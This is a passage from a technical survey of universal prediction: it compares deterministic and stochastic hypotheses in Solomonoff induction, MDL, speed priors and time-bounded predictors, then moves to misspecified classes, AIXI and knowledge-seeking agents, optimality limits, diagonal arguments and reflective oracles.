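For any λ below 1, the total error can be infinite. Suppose λ is 1/2 and the data are fair coin tosses. A hypothesis can include the first n tosses in its own description. This adds about n bits to the hypothesis, which count as only n/2, and removes n bits from the code for the data. Memorizing the tosses therefore shortens the weighted description by about n/2 bits, but such a hypothesis can predict almost anything for the next toss. Li and colleagues compare this with Hutter's result for one-part MDL, where the selected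 program also has to contain the noise.

A percentage tolerance is unsafe for every λ, because the gap it permits grows with the amount of data. For a coin that lands heads with probability 1/4, the best code takes about 0.811 bits per toss. A code that assumes a probability of 0.29 takes about 0.817 bits, which is less than 1% more. A predictor that accepts any score within 1% of the best could therefore use 0.29 forever.

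### The guarantees side by side

In the table, K is the number of bits needed to describe the true source, and the limits leave out additive constants. The entries for the mixture and for two-part MDL assume that the true source is in the class and has prior weight 2^(−K). The two-part limit is for the static method with exact selection. The squared errors count both symbols.

| Predictor | Deterministic source | Noisy source |
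|---|---|---|
| Bayesian mixture, including M | Converges. Total squared error is at most K · ln 2. | Converges, with the same limit. Forecasts of the whole future also converge. |
| One-part MDL | Converges. The correct symbol gets a value below 1 at most K times, but on some machines the number of wrong predictions can be close to 2^K. | May never converge. Errors in the probabilities can stay above a fixed size, and losses can stay above the optimum by a fixed ratio. |
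| Two-part MDL | Converges. Total squared error is at most 21 · 2^K, and in some classes it is proportional to 2^K. | Converges, with the same limit. The error is often much smaller under suitable priors. Forecasts of the whole future also converge. |

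## When programs are limited in length or running time

The equivalence between deterministic and stochastic hypotheses holds for a predictor that runs programs of every length for as long as they take, but such a predictor is uncomputable. A computable predictor has to limit the length of its programs, their running time, or both. Under those limits, the choice between deterministic and stochastic hypotheses can change its forecasts.

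### One hundred bits against 120 coin flips

Suppose the class contains every deterministic program of at most 100 bits, and the programs can't read anything beyond their own code. There are fewer than 2^101 such programs, and each prints one sequence. The data are 120 flips of a fair coin, so each of the 2^120 possible records is equally likely. The chance that any program in the class prints the actual record is below

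2^101 / 2^120 = 2^(−19)

or about one in 520,000. By the 120th flip, every program has almost certainly made a mistake. All the weights are then zero, and the predictor has nothing left to predict with.

The predictor's forecasts become unreliable even earlier. If the programs' outputs covered all possible records evenly, about 64 programs would match the first 95 flips and about two would match the first 100. Two such programs would predict the same next flip half the time. When they do, the predictor is certain of the outcome, and it is wrong in half of those cases.

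A class that includes a fair-coin hypothesis doesn't have this problem. The hypothesis fits easily within 100 bits, gives each flip a probability of 1/2, and has all the weight once the deterministic programs have failed.

Much less noise can also leave the class with no program that fits the data. Suppose a 60-bit law predicts every symbol except about one in a thousand. The 100-bit limit leaves 40 bits for a list of exceptions. Listing three exceptions among 3,000 symbols takes about 32 bits, but listing four among 4,000 takes about 43, so after the fourth exception there is usually no program within the limit that contains the law and fits the data. A stochastic hypothesis needs only about ten extra bits to state the error rate, however many exceptions follow.

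Raising the limit to 200 bits would only postpone the failure to roughly the 200th coin flip. Limiting the running time instead has a similar effect, because a program that runs for T steps can read at most T bits of its own code.

### Letting programs read extra bits

One repair is to limit only the length of a program's code and let the program read more bits from the input tape. This restores the copying program to the class, so the mixture can predict coin flips as well as M does. Any time limit must also grow with the data so that programs can keep reading.

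The limit now applies only to the description of the law, as it would in a stochastic class. A hypothesis that prints one exact sequence consists of the code and everything the program reads. After 120 coin flips, the surviving versions of the copying program have used more than 120 bits, so the class contains deterministic hypotheses longer than 100 bits.

The repair can also make forecasts slow to compute. To find the probability of 120 flips, the predictor has to add up the weights of all the tapes that produce them. The copying program has a simple formula for this total, but using it amounts to treating the program as a stochastic hypothesis. Other programs may have no fast method. For example, a pseudorandom generator that takes its 256-bit seed from the tape can produce a sample quickly, but the probability of a given record of 1,000 symbols is the number of seeds that produce it,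 divided by 2^256. Anyone who could compute this probability quickly could tell the generator's output from true noise, which a secure generator has to prevent.

*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a distribution that is easy to sample from but hard to evaluate. Under a time limit, it therefore matters whether a stochastic hypothesis is a program that draws samples or one that computes probabilities. A program can quickly turn probabilities into samples with the interval-slicing method, but computing probabilities from a sampling program can take exponentially long.

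Complexity theorists who study time-limited induction generally let programs read random bits. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, define a time-bounded universal distribution as the output of a universal machine that receives t random bits and runs for t steps. If a source has an s-bit randomized program that runs within the time limit, this distribution dominates it in the sense that it gives every string at least 2^(−c·s) times its probability under the source, where c is a constant.

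### Weights that fall with running time

A fixed time limit excludes any program that exceeds it, even by one step. A speed prior instead lowers a program's weight gradually as its running time grows. This penalty may also affect the weight of simulated worlds, but its effect on prediction is easier to establish.

Schmidhuber (2002) proposed the first prior of this kind in *The Speed Prior*. It is based on a procedure that runs all programs in phases, which Schmidhuber had described in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. In phase i, each program of ℓ ≤ i bits runs for 2^(i−ℓ) steps. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so the prior gives it half as much probability. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) offers a more intuitive picture, in which a monkey at a keyboard must type a maximum running time before typing the program.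 If the program runs longer than that, its output doesn't count.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, rewrote Schmidhuber's prior as a sum over programs and introduced a variant. Let t(p, x) be the number of steps that program p takes to print x. Up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior is

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2ℓ(p)) / t(p, x)

and the variant is

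S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x)

Under S_Kt, an extra bit of code costs as much as doubling the running time. Under S_Fast, it costs as much as quadrupling it. The two priors can therefore rank the same programs differently:

| Prior | Weight of a 20-bit program that takes 2^30 steps | Weight of a 35-bit program that takes 2^10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| M | 2^(−20) | 2^(−35) |
| S_Fast | 2^(−70) | 2^(−80) |
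| S_Kt | 2^(−50) | 2^(−45) |

Both speed priors predict well if a fast deterministic program generates the data. Suppose a 500-bit program prints the first n symbols in n² steps. S_Kt gives these symbols a probability of at least 2^(−500) / n², so its total log loss is at most 500 + 2 log₂ n bits, or about 540 for a million symbols. A predictor that always names the more probable symbol loses at least one bit with each mistake, so it makes at most 540 mistakes. For S_Fast, the same calculation gives 1,040. These limits grow only logarithmically with the length of the data, while M's limit stays fixed at 500. Filan and colleagues prove this logarithmic growth for every sequence that a program can print in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n).

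For noisy data, they have a guarantee only for S_Kt. It requires that some program can estimate the true probabilities in polynomial time, up to a constant factor. Let L be the expected loss of someone who knows the true probabilities. The expected loss of a predictor based on S_Kt exceeds L by at most

2·D + 2·√(L·D)

where D grows at most in proportion to log n. In the worst case, the excess grows like √(n log n), so the average excess per symbol still goes to zero.

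Fair coin flips show why the proof does not work for S_Fast. On n flips, the copying program reads n + 4 bits and takes about n steps. For 1,000 flips, S_Kt therefore has a log loss of at most about 1,014 bits, 14 more than the true probabilities have. In S_Fast the program's length counts twice, which squares the probability of the noise. The limit is then about 2,018 bits, and the gap between it and the loss of the true probabilities grows with the number of flips.

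A weak limit doesn't prove that the forecasts are bad. With a fair coin, squaring the probabilities gives 1/4 for each symbol, and rescaling restores the correct 1/2. But if a coin lands on 0 three-quarters of the time, squaring gives roughly 9/16 and 1/16, which rescale to 9/10 and 1/10. This is a rough calculation for one family of programs. Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast has no comparable guarantee for noisy data, but they leave the question open.

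| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on a polynomial-time deterministic sequence | Grows at most like log n | Grows at most like log n |
| Excess loss on noisy data with probabilities estimable in polynomial time | No known useful limit | Grows at most like √(n log n) |
| Time that suffices to approximate the prior on any data | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
| Time that suffices on a polynomial-time deterministic sequence | Polynomial | Exponential |

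The prior with a guarantee for noise thus also takes more computation by known methods. No polynomial-time algorithm can approximate either prior closely on all data, for much the same reason that no computable predictor can dominate all computable measures.

Filan and colleagues compare S_Kt with a 1989 method by Vladimir Vovk that does run in polynomial time and can handle noise. Unlike S_Kt, Vovk's method requires the user to choose a time limit for the hypotheses in advance. It can miss sources that need more time.

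A time limit makes a predictor computable, but it can't make its forecasts much better than M's. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains that even enormous time limits can have short descriptions. For example, one Turing machine with only five states runs for 47,176,870 steps before it halts, so a program can use it as a timer. M therefore contains a version of any predictor with this time limit added, which takes only a few extra bits to specify.

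### Fast predictors and pseudorandom data

A speed prior penalizes slow hypotheses, but the predictor may still take exponentially long to compute its forecasts. If the predictor must also be fast, it can miss short programs in its hypothesis class.

This follows from a common assumption in cryptography, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. *The program is still there* (2026) uses the assumption to construct strings of ℓ² symbols that each have a fast program of little more than ℓ bits. No polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding a fast program even half as long as the string. The result concerns large ℓ in general. As an illustration of the scale, if ℓ were 1,000, a string of a million symbols would have a fast program of about 1,000 bits, and an efficient search would almost certainly fail to find one of 500,000 bits.

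A fast predictor, unlike an unlimited one, can't work out the seed of a secure pseudorandom generator. It can't distinguish the output from coin flips, so its best forecast is a probability of 1/2. Even if the world is deterministic, such a predictor would still need stochastic hypotheses. This is a stronger argument for the stochastic view than any that applies to an idealized predictor, because it doesn't depend on whether the noise is real.

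*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) cites a 1990 result that universal extrapolation, the task of continuing the output of any efficient source, is feasible if and only if one-way functions don't exist.

*Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) considers the opposite assumption, that a fast algorithm can estimate the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a given time. Under this assumption, a single polynomial-time predictor works for every source that has an s-bit randomized program with a known time limit. Its forecast is within ε of the true probabilities at all but a fraction δ of positions.

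If δ is fixed, the predictor needs s / (ε²·δ) observations, up to a constant factor. For a 100-bit source with ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 100,000. Even a predictor with unlimited time needs on the order of s/ε² + s/δ, or about 11,000 in this example.

An ideal predictor keeps only the programs that reproduce the entire past, but finding them can require an exponentially long search. Goldberg and colleagues explain that Hirahara and Nanashima avoid this by dividing the past into blocks. Programs can read the earlier blocks and have to reproduce only the part of the current block seen so far. This makes the search fast for most blocks. It also adds a prediction error to each block proportional to the logarithm of the time limit, but longer blocks spread this error over more symbols.

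If one-way functions exist, the required algorithm can't, because it would make universal extrapolation feasible. Without assuming that one-way functions exist, Hirahara and Nanashima also construct a family of polynomial-time predictors that can predict the next bit to any fixed accuracy whenever some efficient predictor can. Such prediction is possible exactly when a fast code can compress the data, block by block, to nearly the theoretical minimum. A short program for the source is therefore no longer enough to guarantee that a limited predictor will succeed, since success also depends on whether it can learn the source efficiently.

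Some recent results show an advantage for deterministic rules in this setting. Voitovych and colleagues study a learner that labels items but does not have to predict which items come next. Any polynomial-time random process can generate the items. The labels follow one fixed rule from a class with a small VC dimension, which is the largest number of items that the class can label in every possible way. With a subroutine that finds a rule consistent with given labels, a single algorithm's share of mistakes shrinks toward zero under every such process.

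The guarantee requires some rule in the class to fit every label exactly. Voitovych and colleagues prove that without this condition, a learner that can only draw complete samples from the process can fail even when the class is very simple. A learner that could sample continuations of the actual past could handle imperfect rules, but for the universal distribution, this sampling is hard if one-way functions exist.

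Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, study how M itself predicts sequences that alternate between arbitrary strings and the values of a fixed function on those strings. M can't predict the arbitrary strings, but it learns the function. Its errors on the function's values, each raised to a fixed power greater than one, have a finite sum. For patterns in general, the proved bound on this sum is exponential in the length of the pattern's program. For these sequences, the bound is polynomial if the function's running time stays below a fixed computable limit. Fast deterministic rules therefore have a much better guarantee, even when no probability distribution describes the rest of the data.

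*Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) obtains efficient predictors by narrowing the class further, to highly repetitive deterministic sequences. For some of these sequences, a predictor can run in nearly linear time, and its number of mistakes grows only as a power of log n.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

Limits on programs can also exclude the true source. A program that simulates every molecule in the atmosphere would take too long to forecast the weather, so a time-limited class would contain only approximations. Statisticians call a class misspecified if it doesn't contain the true source.

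A common way to make deterministic rules tolerate errors is to assume that each rule is wrong at some fixed rate. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford study a class of hypotheses that each combine a rule for labeling items as 0 or 1 with a single error rate for all items. They show that this approach can fail permanently, even if the class contains a good rule with high prior weight.

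In one version of the example, 70% of the items are hard and the rest are easy. A good rule labels every easy item correctly and is wrong on two-sevenths of the hard ones, so its overall error rate is 20%. Infinitely many bad rules also label the easy items correctly, but they are right on the hard ones only by chance, so each has an error rate of 35%.

A sample of 1,000 items contains about 700 hard ones. A particular bad rule labels all of them correctly with probability 2^(−700), but among the first 2^700 or so bad rules, one probably does. Two-part MDL then compares the following code lengths:

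| Hypothesis | Bits for the rule | Bits for the labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good rule with a 20% error rate | A few | 722 | About 722 |
| Lucky bad rule with no errors so far | About 700 | 0 | About 700 |

MDL selects the lucky rule, which will be wrong on 35% of new items. More data do not help, because although the lucky rule soon makes mistakes, another of the many bad rules fits the larger sample, and both totals grow in proportion to the data.

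A Bayesian mixture can fail too. Grünwald and Langford change the example slightly, so that the bad rules are wrong on just over half of the hard items. The mixture then puts nearly all its weight on bad rules, and its error rate also stays close to 35%. The largest gap their proof allows is about 16 percentage points, when the good rule's error rate is 20%. If the good rule is wrong 5% of the time, the error rates of MDL and Bayes can stay at almost 14%. Grünwald and Langford also prove that the average error rate of Bayes can't stay above the entropy of the good rule's errors, which is about 29% for that 5% rate.

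MDL selects the lucky rule because the class gives each rule a single error rate. The bad rules disagree about the hard items, which makes those items recognizable, so a hypothesis could give them a separate error rate. A hypothesis with the good rule, no errors on easy items and a two-sevenths error rate on hard ones would encode the labels in about 604 bits. The lucky rule takes 700 bits, so MDL would then select the good rule. A universal stochastic class contains hypotheses whose error rates vary between items, provided a program can compute those rates.

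The result depends on the prior. Grünwald and Langford give rule number k a weight that falls only about as fast as 1/k, and the possible gap shrinks if the weights fall faster. They concede that people who use decision trees usually give each branch its own error rate, which avoids the problem.

One alternative is to stop measuring errors by code length. Grünwald and Langford consider a method that selects the rule with the smallest value of

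share of errors in the sample + √((ln(1/w) + ln m) / (2m))

where w is the rule's prior weight and m is the number of items. In the example, this gives about 0.26 for the good rule and 0.50 for the lucky one. With enough data, the method's error rate approaches that of the best rule in the class.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) finds a similar failure in linear regression, where the goal is to predict a quantity from a weighted sum of others. The models assume that the noise is equally strong everywhere, but in the data it is not. As the sample grows, Bayesian inference gives its weight to models with more and more variables. The proposed remedy is a tempered likelihood, which raises the probability of the data to a power η, called the learning rate:

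w(h | x) is proportional to w(h) · h(x)^η

With η = 1, this is Bayes' rule. A smaller η gives the data less weight relative to the prior. In the example of the good and lucky rules, η = 1/2 reduces the 722 bits for the good rule's labels to 361 but leaves the 700 bits for naming the lucky rule unchanged, so the good rule scores much better. Setting η = 1/2 is equivalent to setting λ = 2 in the score Li and colleagues use for two-part MDL.

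No fixed value of η works for every problem. If the good rule is wrong on 5% of items and the bad rules on 6%, η has to be below about 0.42. But a very small η slows learning, since even at η = 1/2 the predictor needs twice as much data to reach the same confidence. The 2014 paper therefore proposes SafeBayes, a method that learns η from the data, and reports encouraging results in its regression experiments.

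Tempering doesn't help when every program in the class is strictly deterministic. Each program assigns the data a probability of 0 or 1, and raising either number to a positive power leaves it unchanged.

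## Agents that act, and worlds that contain other predictors

The predictors discussed so far only observe. Their forecasts don't affect the sequence they see, so the data eventually count against a wrong hypothesis. An agent that acts sees only the results of the actions it chooses, so it may never see the data that would correct a mistake. Its world may also contain other agents that are trying to predict it.

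### One choice rule in two forms

The standard idealized agent is AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step, AIXI chooses an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. It aims to maximize the total reward up to some final step m.

A deterministic hypothesis is now a program that reads the actions and prints the percepts, so it fixes one sequence of percepts for each sequence of actions. It must print each percept before it reads any later action. A stochastic hypothesis ν assigns the percepts a probability ν(e₁…e_m ‖ a₁…a_m) that depends on the actions.

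Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give AIXI's beliefs in both forms. With deterministic programs, its choice at step k is

a_k = argmax Σ_{e_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · Σ_p 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the last sum runs over all programs p that print e₁…e_m when given a₁…a_m. With stochastic environments, it is

a_k = argmax Σ_{e_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(e₁…e_m ‖ a₁…a_m)

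where w(ν) is the prior weight of ν. In both rules, each sum over percepts averages over what might happen next, and each "max" assumes that the agent will choose its best action when the time comes.

The last sums in the two rules are equal up to a constant factor, as they are for M. Such a factor hardly matters for long-run prediction, but it can permanently change what an agent does. Suppose an old lever gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, and two hypotheses fit all the data so far. Under one, pulling a new lever brings a reward of 1 at every later step, and under the other, it ends all rewards. The agent pulls the new lever only if the first hypothesis has more than half of the weight. If that weight is 60%, making the first hypothesis ten bits longer reduces it to about 0.15%. The agent then never pulls the new lever, so it never gets the evidence that could restore the weight. *A Formal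 Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) makes the general point that an agent that avoids dangerous actions doesn't explore enough to overcome the bias in its prior.

### Agents that seek knowledge

One response is to build an agent that receives no rewards and whose goal is to explore its world as well as possible. Orseau proposed such an agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* in 2011.

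The early versions are entropy-seeking agents, which choose the actions whose percepts they are least able to predict. They measure this by the entropy of their forecast, the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability of the percept that occurs. Seeking entropy works when all the hypotheses are deterministic, because an agent can then be uncertain about a percept only if its hypotheses disagree, and seeing the percept eliminates some of them.

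With stochastic hypotheses, a result can also be unpredictable because of noise. The entropy of a forecast splits into two parts:

entropy of the forecast = expected information gain + average entropy within the hypotheses

Information gain is the reduction in uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as the entropy of the weights on the hypotheses before a percept minus their entropy afterwards. If every hypothesis is deterministic, all uncertainty about the next percept comes from uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, so seeking high-entropy percepts is the same as seeking information.

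*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes an agent that maximizes expected information gain. The agent doesn't count noise as information, avoids traps it could not escape, and learns to predict the results of actions it does not take.

A machine with two arms shows the difference. The noisy arm shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. The informative arm always shows the same symbol, which is 0 according to a hypothesis with weight 3/4 and 1 according to a hypothesis with weight 1/4. Before the first pull, the values in bits are:

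| Arm | Entropy of the forecast | Part due to noise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Informative | 0.811 | 0 | 0.811 |

The entropy-seeking agent pulls the noisy arm. Its weights don't change, so it faces the same table at every step and keeps pulling the noisy arm forever. It never finds out what the informative arm shows. The information-seeking agent pulls the informative arm once and then knows everything there is to learn.

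*AIXIjs* (2017) reports a simulation of the same problem. The agents explore a grid where a tile next to their starting position produces random percepts. Two entropy-seeking agents stop exploring and watch this tile constantly, while the information-seeking agent ignores it and explores normally.

The information-seeking agent ignores the noisy arm only because a single stochastic hypothesis describes it. Suppose the class contains deterministic hypotheses instead, and the arm's results come from an endless input tape. If each tape counts as a separate hypothesis, every pull eliminates half of the remaining weight and yields one bit of information, so the information-seeking agent pulls the noisy arm forever too. If the results come from a known pseudorandom generator with a 256-bit seed, the arm offers only 256 bits of information, and the agent stops pulling it once it has worked out the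 seed.

The forecasts for the coin and for the input tape are identical, but the theorem that deterministic and stochastic mixtures are equivalent does not extend to these agents, because their goal refers to the hypotheses themselves and the same mixture can be divided into hypotheses in different ways. Making an agent ignore noise requires stochastic hypotheses, or at least grouping the tapes of each program together.

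### Guarantees for acting agents

Solomonoff's convergence theorem guarantees that M eventually predicts well in every computable world. The corresponding guarantee for an agent would be that it eventually acts well in every such world. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, distinguish two versions of this guarantee. A strongly optimal agent's expected future reward converges to the best possible from its current position. A weakly optimal agent only has to meet this standard on average over time, so it can keep exploring, but less and less often.

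No agent is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments. The proof uses two buttons, "up" and "down". If rewards lose 1% of their value with each step of delay, the next 29 steps account for just over a quarter of the total value of the future.

1. In the first environment, "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" pays nothing. At the start of a run of 29 presses of "down", an agent can expect at most three-quarters of the best possible value. A strongly optimal agent must therefore stop making such runs after some time T.
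2. The second environment is the same, except that 29 presses of "down" in a row after time T unlock a reward of 1 for each further press of "down".
3. The agent behaves the same way in both environments, because it never makes the run that would reveal a difference. In the second, it gets an average reward of at most 1/2, while pressing "down" all the time is worth just under 3/4.

Neither environment contains any noise, so the difficulty comes from acting, not from the choice between deterministic and stochastic hypotheses. Adding stochastic environments can't help, because an agent would still have to do well in the deterministic ones.

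If future rewards lose a fixed percentage of their value per step, there is a weakly optimal agent for all deterministic computable environments, although no program can compute it. It resembles AIXI with added periods of exploration. But for an agent that looks further ahead as it gets older, with a discount of 1/(k(k+1)) at step k, even weak optimality is impossible. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI itself is weakly optimal, but Orseau proved in 2010 that it is not, because it eventually stops exploring.

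Both definitions are also more lenient than they sound, because an agent that falls into an inescapable trap counts as optimal afterwards, when no other behavior would do better. Lattimore and Hutter consider this leniency unavoidable for agents that must learn in worlds where some mistakes are permanent.

Knowledge-seeking agents have an easier task because they never have to stop exploring. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* cites proofs that entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents are both strongly optimal, by their own measures of value, in all deterministic computable environments.

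Deterministic hypotheses have an advantage when the class is finite. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) studies an agent that always assumes the most favorable environment still in its class. The agent follows the best plan for that environment until a percept contradicts the environment, then removes it from the class and chooses the next most favorable one.

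In a class with only the two button environments, this agent would assume that the hidden reward exists and press "down" 29 times to unlock it. If the reward didn't appear, it would switch to "up" permanently. The method can work even if the agent's hypothesis is wrong, because as long as no percept contradicts the hypothesis, the agent receives the reward it expected, which is at least as much as the true environment could give. The strategy fails in the class of all computable environments because that class contains a version of the second environment for every T, so the agent always has another test to make.

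For stochastic environments, the agent needs a different rule for removing hypotheses, since an unlikely percept doesn't contradict any of them. Sunehag and Hutter remove an environment when the probability it assigns to the data falls below z times the highest probability that any environment assigns. This rule can remove the true environment. The chance that any particular other environment ever assigns the data more than 1/z times their true probability is at most z, so with N environments the risk of removing the true one is at most z · (N − 1). With ten environments and z = 1/1000, that risk is at most 0.9%.

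| | Finite deterministic class | Finite stochastic class |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for removing an environment | One wrong percept | Probability of the data below z times the highest |
| Risk of removing the true environment | None | At most z · (N − 1) |
| Behavior in the long run | Exactly optimal from some step onward | Within any chosen ε of optimal from some step onward, unless the true environment has gone |
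| Steps at which the agent is more than ε below optimal | At most N · ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ) | No finite limit proved |

Here γ is the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. With ten environments, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the agent falls short by more than ε on at most 460 steps. The proof resembles the one for the halving algorithm. The agent can fall short by that much only soon before a percept contradicts its current hypothesis, and each contradiction eliminates at least one of the ten environments.

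### Sequences that defeat their predictor

Lattimore and Hutter's paper contains another impossibility result with a short proof. For any computable agent that does not randomize, a program can work out the agent's next action and give a reward of 1 only for the other action. The agent then gets no reward, while an agent that did the opposite would always get 1.

The same argument applies to predictors. Suppose a predictor always predicts the symbol that has been more common so far, and predicts 1 if there is a tie. It will be wrong about every symbol in the sequence 010101…. A program can make any computable predictor wrong every time by printing the opposite of each prediction. Hutter's proof that no computable predictor can dominate all computable measures uses this method, which logicians call a diagonal argument.

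A predictor can avoid being wrong every time by randomizing. If it guesses each symbol by tossing a fair coin, it will be right half the time on average, on any sequence that does not depend on the results of its tosses. But it will also learn nothing from sequences that are easy to predict.

Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument in 1963 to criticize Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. In the 2026 chapter *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg turns the argument into a test for any universal method of prediction. The method should be computable and should converge to correct predictions on every computable sequence. No method can do both, because a computable method fails on the computable sequence that always does the opposite of what it predicts.

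Levin's semimeasures avoid the problem for M itself, but not for the predictions made from it. M can be approximated from below, and the class of semimeasures with this property contains M. But a predictor needs the ratio M(xa) / M(x), and Sterkenburg shows that this ratio can't always be approximated from below. If it could, a program could print 1s until the rising estimates show that the predictor gives the next 1 a probability above one-half, then print a 0, and repeat this forever. The predictor would make infinitely many mistakes on the resulting computable sequence, although M is supposed to converge on every computable sequence.

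M's forecasts are only limit-computable. A program can produce estimates that converge to them, but nobody can tell how close the current estimate is. Sterkenburg points out that anyone who uses these estimates has to decide when to stop improving them. If a program makes that decision, the resulting predictor is computable, and it fails on some sequence.

A more powerful predictor faces the same problem if its hypotheses have the same power. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program ever halts. With a halting oracle, a predictor could compute M's forecasts. But if its hypotheses can use the oracle too, one of them can do the opposite of what the predictor predicts. Sterkenburg notes that this happens at every level of a standard hierarchy of increasingly strong oracles, and concludes that there can be no universal prediction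 method.

Solomonoff induction's hypotheses are all programs, but its predictor M is not computable, so none of them describes a world in which M is computed. Two AIXI agents that interact therefore can't model each other correctly, because neither is in the other's hypothesis class.

### Matching pennies and reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game of matching pennies to explain the difficulty. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time, and each knows the other's code.

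If the first player chooses heads, the second can predict this and choose tails. But the first can predict that and choose tails too, so the second should choose heads, and so on. No pair of definite choices is consistent with both players predicting correctly. If each player simulates the other, both simulations run forever. A halting oracle doesn't help, because it answers questions only about ordinary programs, and the opponent is a program that uses the oracle.

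Game theorists solve matching pennies with mixed strategies, in which players choose at random. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone, and the game's only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability 1/2. But this solution treats the players as objects outside the world, while Fallenstein and colleagues wanted to treat them as ordinary parts of it, like rocks or clouds.

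Their solution is a reflective oracle. A program can ask it whether some program T prints 1 with a probability greater than p, and T may use the same oracle. If T always halts and prints 0 or 1, the oracle has to answer as follows:

- If the probability is greater than p, the answer is always yes.
- If the probability is less than p, the answer is always no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may choose its answer at random.

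The last rule blocks the diagonal argument. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will print 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong, because the program would never print 1. Always answering no would also be wrong, since the program would then always print 1. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes half the time. The program then prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the only case in which the oracle may answer randomly.

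The players in matching pennies can now predict each other. The first asks the oracle whether the second will choose heads with probability greater than 1/2, and chooses heads if the answer is yes. The second asks the same question about the first and chooses tails if the answer is yes. If the second player were more likely to choose heads, the first would always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails. If the second were more likely to choose tails, the same reasoning would lead it to choose heads. Both probabilities must therefore be 1/2. All the randomness comes from the oracle's answers. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players built this way always play a Nash equilibrium.

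Someone who prefers deterministic hypotheses could attribute the oracle's random answers to a hidden input tape, as with the noise in M, so the solution doesn't require the world to be fundamentally random. But the players must not be able to read the part of the tape that determines their opponent's choice. If they could, each would know the other's move, and the original contradiction would return. Each player must therefore be uncertain about the other, however much computing time they have.

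The first proof that reflective oracles exist did not show how to find one. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* describes a program whose estimates converge to a reflective oracle. The program lists all possible questions and assigns rounded probabilities to the answers to the first few. It checks these against what the programs those questions are about have printed so far, then moves on to more questions, higher precision and longer running times. When it finds a contradiction, it goes back and changes earlier answers. It returns to each stage only finitely many times, so every answer converges.

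A reflective oracle therefore can't be used to solve the halting problem, even though it answers questions about what programs print. Its random answers don't reveal the information needed.

### A predictor in its own hypothesis class

A reflective oracle also turns every program's semimeasure into a proper probability measure. Suppose a program prints 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle answers as if the probability of 1 were some fixed number between 0.5 and 0.8, and the probability of 0 were the remainder. A predictor can find this number to any precision by repeatedly asking whether the probability of 1 exceeds some value p, halving the range each time.

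The forecasts of a universal mixture of all these measures are computable with the same oracle. The predictor is therefore a member of its own hypothesis class, which is impossible with an ordinary oracle. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows that this membership makes the predictor better at learning rules that cover only part of the data.

Suppose every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, and nothing computable determines the other bits. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that M can fail to learn this rule, though a person would notice it quickly. They chose the other bits using M's forecasts, so that M infinitely often gives the repeated bit a probability well below 1. They also proved that M learns every deterministic rule of this kind if one rescales its forecasts to sum to 1. The failure must therefore come from the probability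 that M leaves unassigned, not from the probability it gives to the wrong bit.

Wyeth and Hutter show why the problem matters for agents by considering a version of AIXI that uses M to predict its own actions as well as its percepts. In a very simple environment, the reward at each step equals the action, so the rewards are the repeated bits. For some sequences of actions, the agent never learns this, though Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would ever choose such actions itself. Rescaling M solves the problem for all deterministic environments, but whether it does for stochastic ones is an open question.

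Kusum proves that the reflective predictor learns both kinds of rule. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule wherever it applies and copies the predictor's forecasts on the remaining bits, the free bits. The two make the same forecasts on the free bits, so their losses there cancel. On the bits the rule covers, dominance limits how much more the predictor can lose than the hypothesis. If the rule is deterministic and takes 100 bits to describe, the predictor's total log loss on those bits is at most 100 bits plus a constant, wherever the free bits come from. The same proof doesn't work for M, because no program can approximate M's forecasts from below, so a hypothesis that copies them may not be in M's class.

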